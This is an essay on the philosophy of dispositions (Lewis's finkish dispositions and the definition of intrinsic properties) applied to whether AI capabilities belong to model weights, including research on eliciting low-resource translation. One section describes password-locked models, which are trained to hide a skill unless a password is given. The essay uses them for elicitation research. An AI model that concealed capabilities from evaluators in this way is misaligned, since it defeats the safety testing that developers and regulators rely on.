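# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Dispositions, and Whether AI Capabilities Reside in Model Weights

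## What a capability, a disposition and a model's weights are

A disposition is a thing's tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass breaks when struck, and it is fragile even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. Some philosophers hold that a thing's dispositions are always intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on how the thing is in itself. Others, including Jennifer McKitrick, hold that some dispositions are extrinsic and depend partly on the thing's surroundings.

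The same question has practical consequences for artificial intelligence. Some AI models show a skill only when a user gives them a particular prompt, a developer trains them further, or extra software surrounds them. Does such a skill belong to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, or to the weights together with something outside them? Developers and regulators test models for dangerous skills, and when a test finds none, they need to know whether the skill was absent or the test failed to bring it out. Anyone who copies a weights file also gets whatever belongs to the weights, but has to supply anything else the skill requires.

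### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear steps. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and what feeds into what. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in those multiplications and additions, often many billions of them. The architecture and weights together determine a mathematical function. A weights file does nothing by itself; a computer has to load it and run the architecture's code on it.

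The function takes in numbers, so text first passes through a tokenizer, a fixed procedure that cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a number. For any sequence of tokens the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the person running the model can choose. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The first has a probability of about 73% at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5. A sampling method then picks one token, and the program adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the whole computation on the longer sequence. Translating a sentence takes perhaps thirty such rounds.

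The weights alone do not determine a model's output. If an evaluator replaces the tokenizer with one that numbers the same tokens differently, the same weights produce gibberish. The tokenizer, the sampling method, the input text and any tools are background conditions that the evaluator sets, and every test of a model is run under some choice of them.

A prompt is the text a model receives and continues, which may include instructions, worked examples or whole documents. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan of work. Neither changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, which changes its weights or adds new ones. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model produces attempts and a score for each attempt determines how the weights change.

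### The marks of a disposition

McKitrick (2003) identifies dispositions by four marks. First, a disposition has a manifestation, the response that occurs (the glass breaks). Second, it has circumstances in which the manifestation occurs, also called the stimulus (something strikes the glass). Third, a counterfactual, or statement about what would happen if something were the case, is true of the object (if something struck the glass, it would break). Fourth, the property can be described in overtly dispositional terms, such as "the disposition to break when struck". A reply to McKitrick, *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, treats the four marks as a strict definition and argues that a simpler one is enough: an object has a disposition if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain manner. Capabilities of AI models seem to satisfy both definitions, so we don't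 need to choose between them yet.

The counterfactual is the mark of a disposition that has drawn the most attention. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to give response M in circumstances C if and only if it would give M if C were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out a series of counterexamples, and philosophers have typically responded by refining the analysis while keeping its general form.

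Everyday words for dispositions, such as "fragile", leave the stimulus unspecified, and this problem is more pressing for AI. Striking surely counts as a stimulus for fragility, but it is less clear whether twisting or shaking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates these conventional terms from canonical descriptions, which specify the stimulus and manifestation in full. "Can translate from Chintang", a language with very little text on the web, is also a conventional description. It might mean that the model produces a good translation on a plain request, when the prompt also contains a dictionary, or after a day of fine-tuning. Those are three different dispositions, and a model may have one and lack the others. Two people who disagree over whether a model "can" translate may simply have different dispositions in mind, though specifying which ones they mean may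 not settle every such disagreement.

### Capabilities as dispositions

The first reason to count a capability as a disposition is that a model keeps it while idle. A model can still translate after the last user logs off, just as a glass is still fragile when nothing is striking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. The encyclopedia also lists "capability" among the words philosophers have used for dispositions, alongside "power", "capacity" and "tendency".

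In the preprint *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. The probability that a system manifests a capability depends on the demands of the task, while the probability that it manifests a propensity depends on incentives, such as a hint that nobody is watching. They write this probability as p(v | π, θ), where v is a behaviour, π is the properties of the context and θ is the properties of the system. On their account, measuring a disposition means holding the system fixed, varying π and observing how the probability changes. For arithmetic, π might be the number of digits in the problem.

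On this view, a score of 62.5% on a set of competition problems does not measure mathematical capability, because it does not show how success falls off as problems get harder. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Someone counts five reactions out of eight and concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%.

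They also say that an AI model's parameters and architecture play the part of the glass's molecular structure. Philosophers call such a structure the causal basis of a disposition, meaning the property that combines with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. In a model, the parameters and architecture combine with the problem to cause a right or wrong answer. Capabilities, like dispositions, also come in degrees and can be compared between things that nobody has tested side by side.

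A second paper, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), draws on psychological testing and treats a capability as a hidden quantity that explains and predicts success across tasks. In its basic model the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is now the level of the capability, b the difficulty of the task, a how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers the probability of success, whereas too much of a propensity such as caution can be as bad as too little. Both papers hold that a capability lies behind performance and is distinct from it, but they share an author, José Hernández-Orallo, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had reached the idea independently.

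Voudouris and colleagues define dispositions as *intrinsic* features of systems, but McKitrick and her opponents disagree about whether all dispositions are intrinsic. The case for treating capabilities as dispositions does not depend on the answer, because neither the four marks nor the observation about idle models requires dispositions to be intrinsic.

The assumption looks harmless because one is free to choose the bearer, the thing to which one ascribes the capability. The word "model" may refer to the bare parameterised function, to that function with a system prompt and safety filters, or to a whole product with retrieval tools. Voudouris and colleagues count these as different systems with different dispositions, and see no universally correct choice among them. They point out that a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, and that an evaluator should take care not to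 measure the glass and box together by mistake. Because the choice is free, one can keep every capability intrinsic by drawing the system's boundary wide enough. If a model translates only with a dictionary attached, one can ascribe the capability to the model and dictionary together, so that the dictionary is part of the bearer. This is consistent, but it does not settle what to say about the weights.

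### Revealing a capability or creating one

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list this question among the field's open problems. They argue that even in the simplest use, the result depends on both the model and an elicitation protocol, which is the prompt or fine-tuning process that an evaluator uses to bring out a skill. Their example is a model that can add. If its prompt includes a complete explanation of how to multiply by repeated addition, with demonstrations, the model will multiply. An evaluator who cannot tell whether the prompt revealed an existing capability or induced a new one may credit the model with something that the prompt supplied.

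Part of the trouble is that "capability" has no agreed definition. Anwar and colleagues sketch three candidates, and a model may have a capability under one but not another. The first ties a capability to a set of inputs, so that a model's function f has capability g over a domain A if f approximates g on A. Whether a model can multiply then depends on whether A includes prompts that contain the explanation. Under the second, a model can add if any part of its network performs addition, even if that part is never active. This definition places the capability in the weights. The third, borrowed from psychometrics, identifies capabilities with the hidden factors that best explain differences in performance across many models.

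Two hypothetical models help clarify the question. Both produce worthless output when someone asks them, with no further help, to translate a passage into English from a certain language with few speakers.

- **Model A.** Its developers trained it to translate the language well. They then trained it to produce the output of a model that could not, except when the prompt contains a password. With the password, it translates well.
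- **Model B.** It never had a sentence of the language in its training. With a grammar book of the language in its prompt, it translates well.

In both cases the weights stay the same, and the model translates only once some text is added. Yet it is natural to say that A could translate all along, and much less natural to say it of B. The grammar book contains a great deal of information about the language, but the password contains none, so whatever A's translations draw on must have been in the weights already.

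A has real counterparts. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made them for coding, mathematics and other tasks, though not for translation. They fine-tuned a strong model on a mix of prompts with the password, paired with good answers, and prompts without it, paired with answers from a much weaker model. For coding, a model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with one billion.

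Greenblatt and colleagues describe the result by distinguishing exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that "doesn't itself effectively provide the capability in question". Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into a prompt for translating French words is not. So A possesses the capability to translate and B does not, which matches the natural verdict. The distinction is informal, and the word "effectively" is vague.

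Real experiments are less clear-cut than B. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on Kalamang, a newly documented language that they believed was absent from its training data. They scored translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how much the characters and words overlap with a reference translation. From Kalamang into English, the model scored 12.7 when simply asked to translate and 34.4 with a whole grammar book in the prompt. With only the book's example sentences and word pairs, it scored 34.7, so the grammatical explanations did not improve translation in that direction.

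Newer models show the same partial gains. In *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax*, Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra sentences from several small languages, first alone, then with dictionary entries, and then with both dictionary entries and a hand-made grammatical analysis of each sentence.

| Language | Plain request | With dictionary | With dictionary and analysis |
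|---|---|---|---|
| Chintang | 12.7 | 21.8 | 29.5 |
| Coptic | 49.6 | 50.3 | 51.2 |

The extra material hardly raised the chrF++ score for Coptic, which Thronson and colleagues think the model had already learned substantially in training. It more than doubled the score for Chintang, of which the model appeared to have learned almost nothing. That is what one would expect if the prompt was supplying something the weights lacked. But the team did not check what was in the training data, and an outside evaluator can rarely confirm that a model was never trained on a language, as B is defined to be. Later models also soon learn languages that earlier ones had not. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that average scores on low-resource translation rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, with the best recent models at about 0.74.

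In cases like B, the result still depends on the model as well as the prompt. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, kept the weights fixed and varied the prompt. They had one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, translate from English into Kalamang with and without language material in the prompt. On a related measure, which runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.256 with the material and 0.147 without. Aycock and colleagues also kept the examples fixed and varied the model. When they gave the same Kalamang examples to a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score rose from 12.5 to only 22.1, whereas Gemini's had reached 34.7. The two models started with about the same score and received the same examples, so the difference in how much they improved must come from the models.

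In the same experiments, five example sentences (about 800 tokens) raised Gemini's score to 33.4, within a point of its score with the entire grammar book (nearly 100,000 tokens). A prompt containing the whole book looks like a clear case of a prompt that provides the capability, but it is harder to say that of five sentences.

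## How philosophers define an intrinsic property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) introduces the distinction with mass, which is intrinsic, and weight, which is extrinsic. An astronaut has the same mass on the Moon as on Earth but only about a sixth of the weight, because mass depends on the astronaut alone, while weight also depends on the pull of whatever large body is nearby. David Lewis's *Extrinsic Properties* (1983) also counts shape, charge and internal structure as intrinsic, and being a brother, being in debt and thinking of Vienna as at least partly extrinsic.

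A property can involve a relation and still be intrinsic. Having longer legs than arms, for example, involves a relation between a person's own parts. A description can also mention an outside object just to pick out a property. Saying that a model has "as many parameters as GPT-2" can be a way of giving a number, about 1.5 billion. The property is then relationally specified but still intrinsic, because the model would have had that many parameters even if nobody had built GPT-2.

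### The circle

Lewis's best-known way of drawing the distinction uses duplicates. If a thing has an intrinsic property, so does any perfect duplicate of it, but duplicates in different surroundings can differ in their extrinsic properties. A perfect duplicate, in turn, is anything that has the same intrinsic properties as the original. A duplicate of the astronaut must therefore have the same mass but need not have the same weight. These definitions are circular, so someone who didn't already know whether weight was intrinsic could not find out from them.

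Lewis saw three ways to respond. Philosophers could reject the whole family of notions as unintelligible, which he thought absurd. They could leave one notion undefined and use it to explain the others, which he thought acceptable but disappointing. Or they could define one notion in terms from outside the family, which he thought would be best.

Jaegwon Kim had made a proposal of this last sort, which Lewis restated using two terms. A thing is *accompanied* if it coexists with some contingent object wholly distinct from itself, and *lonely* if it does not. A contingent object is one that might not have existed, so numbers don't count if they exist necessarily. A thing's own parts don't count either. On Kim's proposal, a property is intrinsic if a lonely thing could have it. An astronaut alone in the universe could have a mass of 80 kilograms but could not be a brother.

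Being lonely passes Kim's test, because a lonely thing can have that property, but it is extrinsic. Lewis also gives a less artificial example, being the fattest pig. A pig alone in the universe would be the fattest pig, so this property passes the test too, but a pig can lose it when another pig eats more.

### Lewis's route through natural properties

Lewis's own solution began with the fundamental properties that make things resemble each other, which he called perfectly natural properties. The likely candidates are physical properties such as mass and charge. In the version he published in 1986, two things are duplicates if one can pair their parts so that paired parts have the same perfectly natural properties and stand in the same perfectly natural relations. A property is intrinsic if it never differs between duplicates, whether actual or merely possible.

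Two things are duplicates only if their parts match and are arranged in the same way. Marshall illustrates this in *Analyses of Intrinsicality in terms of Naturalness* with two pairs of electrons, one pair a metre apart and the other two metres apart. The individual electrons are alike, but the pairs are not duplicates. For the same reason, two drives that store the same numbers in a different order are not duplicates.

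This escapes the circle only if one can explain "perfectly natural" without using "intrinsic". Marshall argues that Lewis's 1983 version doesn't meet this condition. Lewis had borrowed the notion from David Armstrong's theory of universals, which allowed extrinsic universals, so he had to exclude those explicitly. The 1986 version does better if "perfectly natural" means "simple". A property that a thing has because of its relations to other things can be analysed into simpler relations, so it isn't simple.

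### The definition of 1998

Lewis and Langton's *Defining ‘intrinsic’* (1998, reprinted 1999) makes Kim's idea stricter. They start from the thought that whether a thing is lonely or accompanied should neither rule out an intrinsic property nor guarantee it. So they require four cases to be possible: a lonely thing has the property, a lonely thing lacks it, an accompanied thing has it, and an accompanied thing lacks it. They call a property that meets all four conditions *independent of accompaniment*.

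Being a cube meets these conditions, and being lonely does not, since no accompanied thing can be lonely. But some contrived extrinsic properties also meet them, such as being either a lonely cube or an accompanied non-cube. Lonely cubes and accompanied spheres have this property, while lonely spheres and accompanied cubes lack it. It is extrinsic because a cube that has it would lack it if there were a single pebble elsewhere in the universe.

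Langton and Lewis therefore exclude disjunctive properties. Merely being expressible with "or" does not make a property disjunctive, because every property is ("cube" is equivalent to "red cube or cube that isn't red"). A disjunctive property is one that can be expressed as a disjunction of natural properties, or of conjunctions of them, and is much less natural than the properties it joins. The remaining steps are short:

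1. A property is *basic intrinsic* if it is independent of accompaniment and is neither disjunctive nor the negation of a disjunctive property.
2. Two things are *duplicates* if they have exactly the same basic intrinsic properties.
3. A property is *intrinsic* if it never differs between duplicates, actual or possible.

The last step brings back harmless properties that the ban on disjunctions had excluded. Being a cube or a sphere may be disjunctive, but two things with the same basic intrinsic properties can't differ in whether they have it, so it counts as intrinsic. The ban is still essential because if an extrinsic property got onto the basic list, two things would have to share it to count as duplicates, and it would then automatically count as intrinsic.

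The 1998 definition assumes less about naturalness than Lewis's earlier one. It requires only a judgement that contrived combinations of properties are much less natural than the properties they combine, not a list of fundamental properties. Weatherson (2001), in *Intrinsic Properties and Combinatorial Principles*, notes that the definition is meant to work whether naturalness is left unexplained, rests on a theory of universals, or reflects the role a property plays in science or common sense.

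### Four properties of a network

The table applies the four conditions to some of a trained network's properties, taking the drive that stores the network as the object.

| Property | Lonely thing can have it | Lonely thing can lack it | Accompanied thing can have it | Accompanied thing can lack it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having seven billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intrinsic |
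| Being the largest model there is | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extrinsic |
| Being the largest model yet trained | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extrinsic |
| Being stored in Dublin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extrinsic |

A drive alone in the universe cannot be in Dublin, because Dublin would not exist. Strictly, the 1998 definition covers only *qualitative* properties, which don't concern any particular individual or place, but a lonely drive also cannot have the qualitative property of being stored in a capital city. Nor could it hold the largest model yet trained, since training requires data and computers outside the drive.

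Without the word "trained", the property is being the largest model, which behaves like being the fattest pig. The only model in the universe would be the largest by default, so this property passes all four conditions, just as having seven billion parameters does. The exclusion of disjunctive properties therefore has to separate them. Anything that isn't the largest model is either not a model or a model accompanied by one at least as large. If that is a disjunctive property, its negation, being the largest model, cannot be basic. Duplicates can then differ in it, because an exact copy of the drive might exist alongside a larger model.

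Having seven billion parameters may not be a basic property either. One drive stores a number magnetically and another as electric charge, so a physical description of the property might need a long list of alternatives. But the property still counts as intrinsic, because drives that match in every basic intrinsic property store the same numbers. It is less clear whether stored numbers count as *parameters* if no program treats them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about the example of long legs, since whether something is a leg may depend on more than the thing itself. Asking about the pattern of bits on the drive instead avoids the problem.

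### Objections to the definition

In 2001, Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons proposed a counterexample, the property of being such that there is a cube. If a universe contains a cube, everything in it has this property. A lonely cube has the property, a lonely sphere lacks it, and accompanied things may have it or lack it. The property is plainly extrinsic, so the definition fails unless the property is disjunctive.

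Langton and Lewis (2001), in *Marshall and Parsons on ‘Intrinsic’*, replied that being such that there is a cube is a disjunctive property. One can express it as "being either a cube or a non-cube accompanied by a cube", and they judged it much less natural than either of those two properties. Marshall's later survey rejects a similar judgement. If a property is more natural the more briefly one can define it in fundamental terms, "there is a cube" should be more natural than "there is a cube other than this thing", because its definition is shorter. The reply fails on that measure, and Langton and Lewis did not offer another on which it succeeds.

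Stephen Yablo's objection is also about naturalness. The definition has to exclude the property of being the only round thing because its negation is disjunctive. But that negation can be phrased as "accompanied by a round thing, if round", which differs from "accompanied by a round thing, and round" only in having "if" instead of "and". It isn't obvious that such a small change makes a property much less natural. Yablo also thought it odd that whether a property is intrinsic should depend on such judgements at all.

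An argument by Marshall and Parsons suggests that defining an intrinsic property requires naturalness or some similar notion. Suppose there are only three possible universes: one containing an electron and a positron, one containing just an electron, and one containing just a positron. Being an electron is an intrinsic property, while the contrived property of being either an accompanied electron or a lonely positron is extrinsic. Yet each belongs to one thing in the universe of two and to one thing in a universe of one, so a description using only logic, possibility and the relation of part to whole cannot distinguish them.

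Weatherson tried to repair the definition by adding principles about which combinations of properties are possible. Under one principle, if things can have each of two intrinsic properties, some possible universe contains one thing with the first property and another thing with the second. If "there is a cube" were intrinsic, "there is no cube" would be too, and a single universe could contain something with each. That is impossible, so the property is extrinsic. However, Marshall gives another example, having a part that is one metre away from something. A thing can have this property because of how its own parts are arranged or because of something outside it, and principles about possible combinations don't seem to show that it is extrinsic.

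Theodore Sider (2001), in *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties*, objected using more ordinary properties. He calls a property *maximal* if, roughly, a thing that has it has no large parts that also have it. Weatherson gives the example of a house. Someone who buys a house also buys the house minus one window ledge, but has not bought two houses. If the ledge had never existed, the rest would have been a house. So whether something is a house depends partly on what is attached to it, and the same is true of being a rock. Yet the definition counts being a rock as intrinsic, because it is independent of accompaniment and seems natural by everyday standards.

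Lewis found several of the alleged counterexamples unconvincing but still revised the definition in *Redefining ‘Intrinsic’* (2001). He proposed a stricter standard for when a property counts as non-disjunctive, so that the definition would depend less on disputed comparisons of naturalness.

A last difficulty concerns properties that everything has necessarily. If numbers exist necessarily, then everything has the property of being such that there is a number. Duplicates can't differ in this property, so it is intrinsic under this definition, although it seems to be about numbers, not the thing that has it. Some philosophers accept that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead concludes that "never differs between duplicates" captures a slightly different notion from the usual one, on which a thing has its intrinsic properties in virtue of how it itself is.

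Most of these disputes matter little to someone who wants to test a drive or a server. The definition uses naturalness to explain what a duplicate is, but people can often recognise a duplicate of a concrete object without that explanation. For example, nobody needs a theory of naturalness to see that an exact copy of a drive could exist in a universe without cubes. This approach in effect leaves "duplicate" undefined, which Lewis found acceptable but disappointing. Properties that everything has also cause no problem, because they cannot distinguish one model from another.

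Sider's objection does carry over to networks, because they have large parts and are themselves parts of larger products. The first 79 layers of an 80-layer network do not count as a second model inside it, yet an exact copy of those layers, stored alone, might well count as a model. If so, being a model is an extrinsic property, even if the numbers stored in the layers are intrinsic to them. An evaluator who asks what "the model" can do therefore has to specify which object they mean.

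### The duplication test

The test for a particular object and property has five steps.

1. Fix the bearer, by saying exactly which object is supposed to have the property.
2. Copy the bearer exactly, including all its parts and their arrangement.
3. Vary the surroundings of the copy, including its past.
4. Hold the laws of nature fixed.
5. See whether the property can change. If it can, it is extrinsic.

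The list includes the past because some properties depend on what happened before a thing had them. Suppose developers trained model A to translate a language and then to hide the skill, while model B's training data did not include the language. Now imagine that a faulty machine accidentally wrote A's exact bits onto one blank drive and B's onto another. The new drives would be duplicates of those that hold A and B, but nobody would have trained the networks on them. The training histories of A and B are therefore extrinsic, while the numbers that training produced are intrinsic. This does not settle whether networks with the same numbers always share the ability to translate.

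The fourth step compares only duplicates under the actual laws, whereas Lewis's definition compares duplicates across all possible universes, including ones with other laws. This restriction is useful for dispositions. A copy of a fragile glass might survive any blow if the laws governing chemical bonds were different, and without the restriction, that would make fragility extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a corresponding notion, on which a property counts as intrinsic if the way a thing is in itself, together with the laws, guarantees that it has the property. According to the encyclopedia, this isn't what philosophers usually mean by "intrinsic", because a property that the laws guarantee need not be one that the thing has in itself. For instance, being in a universe where nothing travels faster than light passes the restricted test. A capability that passes this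 test should therefore be called intrinsic only in the sense that the surroundings make no difference to it under the actual laws.

One case in which a change of surroundings affects a property is enough to show that the property is extrinsic. But a property can be extrinsic even if no existing duplicates differ in it. The encyclopedia's example is being a popular man with a mass of 500 kilograms. If no such man exists, no two actual duplicates differ in this property, but two possible duplicates could, since one might be popular and the other not. To show that a property is intrinsic, one needs a reason to think that *no* change of surroundings would affect it.

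One thing may have a property intrinsically while another has the same property extrinsically. The encyclopedia also gives the example of being either made of tin or married. A lump of tin and all its exact copies have this property whatever their surroundings, but a married person has it only because of their relation to someone else. Similarly, one model might be able to translate a language whatever its surroundings, while another might be able to do so only because of its surroundings.

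Whether a property is intrinsic can also depend on the choice of bearer. Suppose a model produces forty tokens a second. If the bearer is the drive that holds the weights, the speed is extrinsic, because an exact copy of the drive connected to a slower processor would produce fewer. If the bearer is the whole server, an exact copy includes the processor, but a hot room might still slow it down, so the speed it actually reaches is extrinsic too. One could instead include the circumstances in the property and ask whether the server *would* produce forty tokens a second in a cool room. That property is a disposition, and the server might keep it even while the room is hot.

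## Lewis's argument that dispositions belong to the thing alone

The duplication test shows what would make a disposition intrinsic, but not whether any disposition is. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, held that all dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, whatever surrounds them. He relied on this principle while repairing an older account, on which a thing's dispositions depend only on what it would do if tested.

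### The simple conditional analysis and the electro-fink

The older account is the *simple conditional analysis*, the simplest counterfactual analysis. In Lewis's notation, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if s acted on it at t. The analysis is appealing partly because it is economical. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* explains that the analysis would reduce a rather mysterious property to a pair of possible events, such as a blow and a breakage.

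C. B. Martin refuted the simple analysis in 1994 with an imaginary machine, the electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin's machine is connected to a dead wire and makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the wire is live according to the simple analysis, even though it is dead as long as nothing touches it.

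The machine can also run in reverse, cutting the power to a live wire at the moment something touches it. No current would flow in a test, so the simple analysis makes the opposite mistake and counts the wire as dead, although it is live until it is touched.

A *fink* is something that would remove a disposition as soon as its stimulus arrived, and a disposition that would be removed this way is *finkish*. The dead wire has a *finkish lack* because it lacks a disposition that the stimulus would immediately give it.

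One objection is that if the live wire took even a moment to go dead, some current would surely flow first, as the simple analysis requires. If it went dead instantly, the example would need a kind of causation unlike anything in ordinary life, and we might not trust our judgements about it. Lewis replied that many dispositions take time to produce their response. Suppose the response is enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone, rather than any current at all. The reversed electro-fink could then be an ordinary fast circuit-breaker that stops the process partway through.

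### The sorcerer's glass

A defender of the simple analysis might say instead that the wire and the machine form a single device, which is disposed to shut itself off. On this view, it is a mistake to consider the wire's tendency to conduct apart from its tendency to stop conducting.

Lewis answered with a case in which the protection comes entirely from outside. A sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass, an exact duplicate of others from the same production line. He watches it without altering it, but if anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that makes it sturdy before it can break. The glass would not break if struck, so on the simple analysis it is not fragile, even though its unguarded duplicates plainly are.

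The unguarded glasses are disposed to break when struck and are not disposed to turn sturdy when struck, so Lewis concluded from his principle about duplicates that the same is true of the guarded glass. Only the sorcerer has a disposition to protect the guarded glass. Lewis admitted that the simple analysis is somewhat plausible, but he found the principle more plausible and gave up the analysis where the two conflicted.

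Sungho Choi defends the simple analysis by specifying the stimulus more carefully. In *The Simple vs. Reformed Conditional Analysis of Dispositions* (2006), he argues that fragility is a disposition to break when struck in the absence of sorcerers and other interference. The guarded glass would break in those circumstances, so it counts as fragile. But it doesn't count as disposed to break when simply struck, while its unguarded duplicates do, so that disposition becomes extrinsic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. *On Two Recent Defenses* also objects that nobody can list every possible kind of interference. If the list ends with "and anything else that would stop a fragile thing from breaking", the analysis uses fragility to explain fragility.

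A single counterexample is enough to refute the simple analysis, so the sorcerer's glass is a strong case against it. The example gives weaker support to the principle that *all* dispositions are intrinsic, because someone could agree that fragility is intrinsic and still think that other dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings.

The example also works only because the sorcerer waits until the glass is struck before casting his spell. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield imagines that the sorcerer instead enchants the glass in advance, so that it will turn rubbery by itself when struck. The protection is then part of the glass, so every exact duplicate has it too. Handfield doubts that this glass is fragile, whereas Lewis's final analysis allows it to be disposed both to break and not to break.

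### Willie and his brother

Lewis also gave a more ordinary example than the sorcerer. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who attacks him will get hurt, because he has a big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Having such a brother is an extrinsic property of Willie, and it would help cause an attacker's injuries, just as a glass's structure helps cause its breaking. If extrinsic properties could be the causal basis of a disposition, Willie himself would be disposed to harm attackers. Lewis thought this was plainly wrong, and that the disposition belongs to the brother, because its causal basis is the brother's own strength and temper.

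This case is less decisive than the glass. Lewis introduced Willie as a dangerous man to mess with, and most people would describe him that way. The description could be a loose way of talking about the brother, as Lewis took it, or a true description of Willie in his actual circumstances. McKitrick's argument for extrinsic dispositions draws on descriptions of the second kind.

Lewis accepted that his view might force him to deny that electrons are disposed to repel one another. They repel one another because of their negative charge, and if physicists found that charge was really a state of some surrounding medium, it would be extrinsic. He preferred that risk to saying what he thought was the wrong thing about Willie.

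### Armstrong's argument

David Armstrong also concluded that dispositions are intrinsic, but his argument doesn't depend on finks. A piece of glass can be brittle and never break, so its brittleness cannot consist in anything that happens to it. Armstrong identified brittleness with a lasting state of the glass that helps cause it to break when struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that a disposition is by definition the property that plays a certain causal role, and the causal basis in fact plays that role, so the disposition is the causal basis. If the basis is an intrinsic state of the glass, the disposition is intrinsic too.

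McKitrick objects that this begs the question. Someone who believes in extrinsic dispositions can agree that there must be a lasting cause but deny that it always lies wholly within the thing. Willie is safe even while nobody is threatening him, and his relation to his brother keeps him safe all that time. Armstrong's argument gives a reason to think that something lasts between one test and the next, but placing it inside the thing requires a further premise, which is what the two sides dispute.

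### Building the reformed analysis

Lewis still thought a conditional could explain dispositions, provided it was about the causal basis. He assumed that every disposition has one, or at least set aside any that do not. A reversed fink removes the basis. In a finkish lack, the basis is missing until the stimulus brings it about.

This suggests that a thing has a disposition if it already has the right property before the test, and would respond if it kept that property for long enough. A first attempt might read:

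*x has some property B at t, and if s acted on x at t and x kept B until some later time t′, x would give r.*

The requirement to keep B deals with the guarded glass. If the glass were struck, it would lose the structure that makes it fragile. But if it were struck and *kept* that structure, it would break. Both statements can be true because the second concerns a more far-fetched situation than the first.

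Lewis showed that we cannot test whether a glass is fragile by asking whether it would break if struck while its whole intrinsic character stayed the same. A glass that did not change could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would never break. Similarly, a neural network's weights stay fixed while it answers a prompt, but the intermediate results of its calculations must change for it to produce an answer.

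The first attempt is still too generous. Suppose the sorcerer instead guards a sturdy blue glass, and will make it fragile if anything strikes it. This glass has a finkish lack of fragility. Now let B be its colour. If something struck the glass and it stayed blue, it would break, so the first attempt counts it as fragile. Lewis therefore required B to do some of the causing:

*If s acted on x at t and x kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together cause x to give r.*

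Being blue does not help to cause the breaking, so this version rules it out.

Lewis credited Martin with pointing out another problem. Suppose a glass breaks only if it has both thin walls and brittle material. This one has thin walls but tough material, and the sorcerer will make the material brittle if anything strikes it. The thin walls would then be a cause of the breaking, though not the whole cause. Under the second version, the glass would be fragile even though its material was tough until the blow. To exclude such cases, Lewis required an *x-complete* cause, which includes all the intrinsic properties of x that the response needs but may omit things outside x, such as the hardness of the floor on which a glass lands.

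The last requirement is that B be intrinsic. Without it, Willie's having a brother could count as a basis, and two duplicates could differ in their dispositions because only one of them had a protector. The *reformed conditional analysis* is then as follows:

*A thing x is disposed at t to respond to s with r if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time t′, if s acted on x at t and x kept B until t′, s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.*

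Lewis added the word "intrinsic" to his analysis to fit his principle about duplicates, so the analysis is not independent evidence for that principle. It also does not guarantee the principle. *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* (2010) distinguishes the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic from the claim that all their causal bases are, which philosophers often conflate. A glass wrapped in packing material shows how the second claim can be true while the first is false. The glass would keep its structure when struck and still not break, so the reformed analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck, although its unwrapped duplicate is.

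Lewis's preferred response was to specify the stimulus more fully, as "struck without packing", which gives a disposition that both glasses have. But Choi defends the simple analysis in much the same way, and concludes that Lewis's defence of his new analysis removes his reason for abandoning the simple one. The dispute matters less for someone testing a model, who can specify the stimulus in full. Whichever analysis is right, it is useful to require a basis that existed before the test.

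### Two questions to ask about a model

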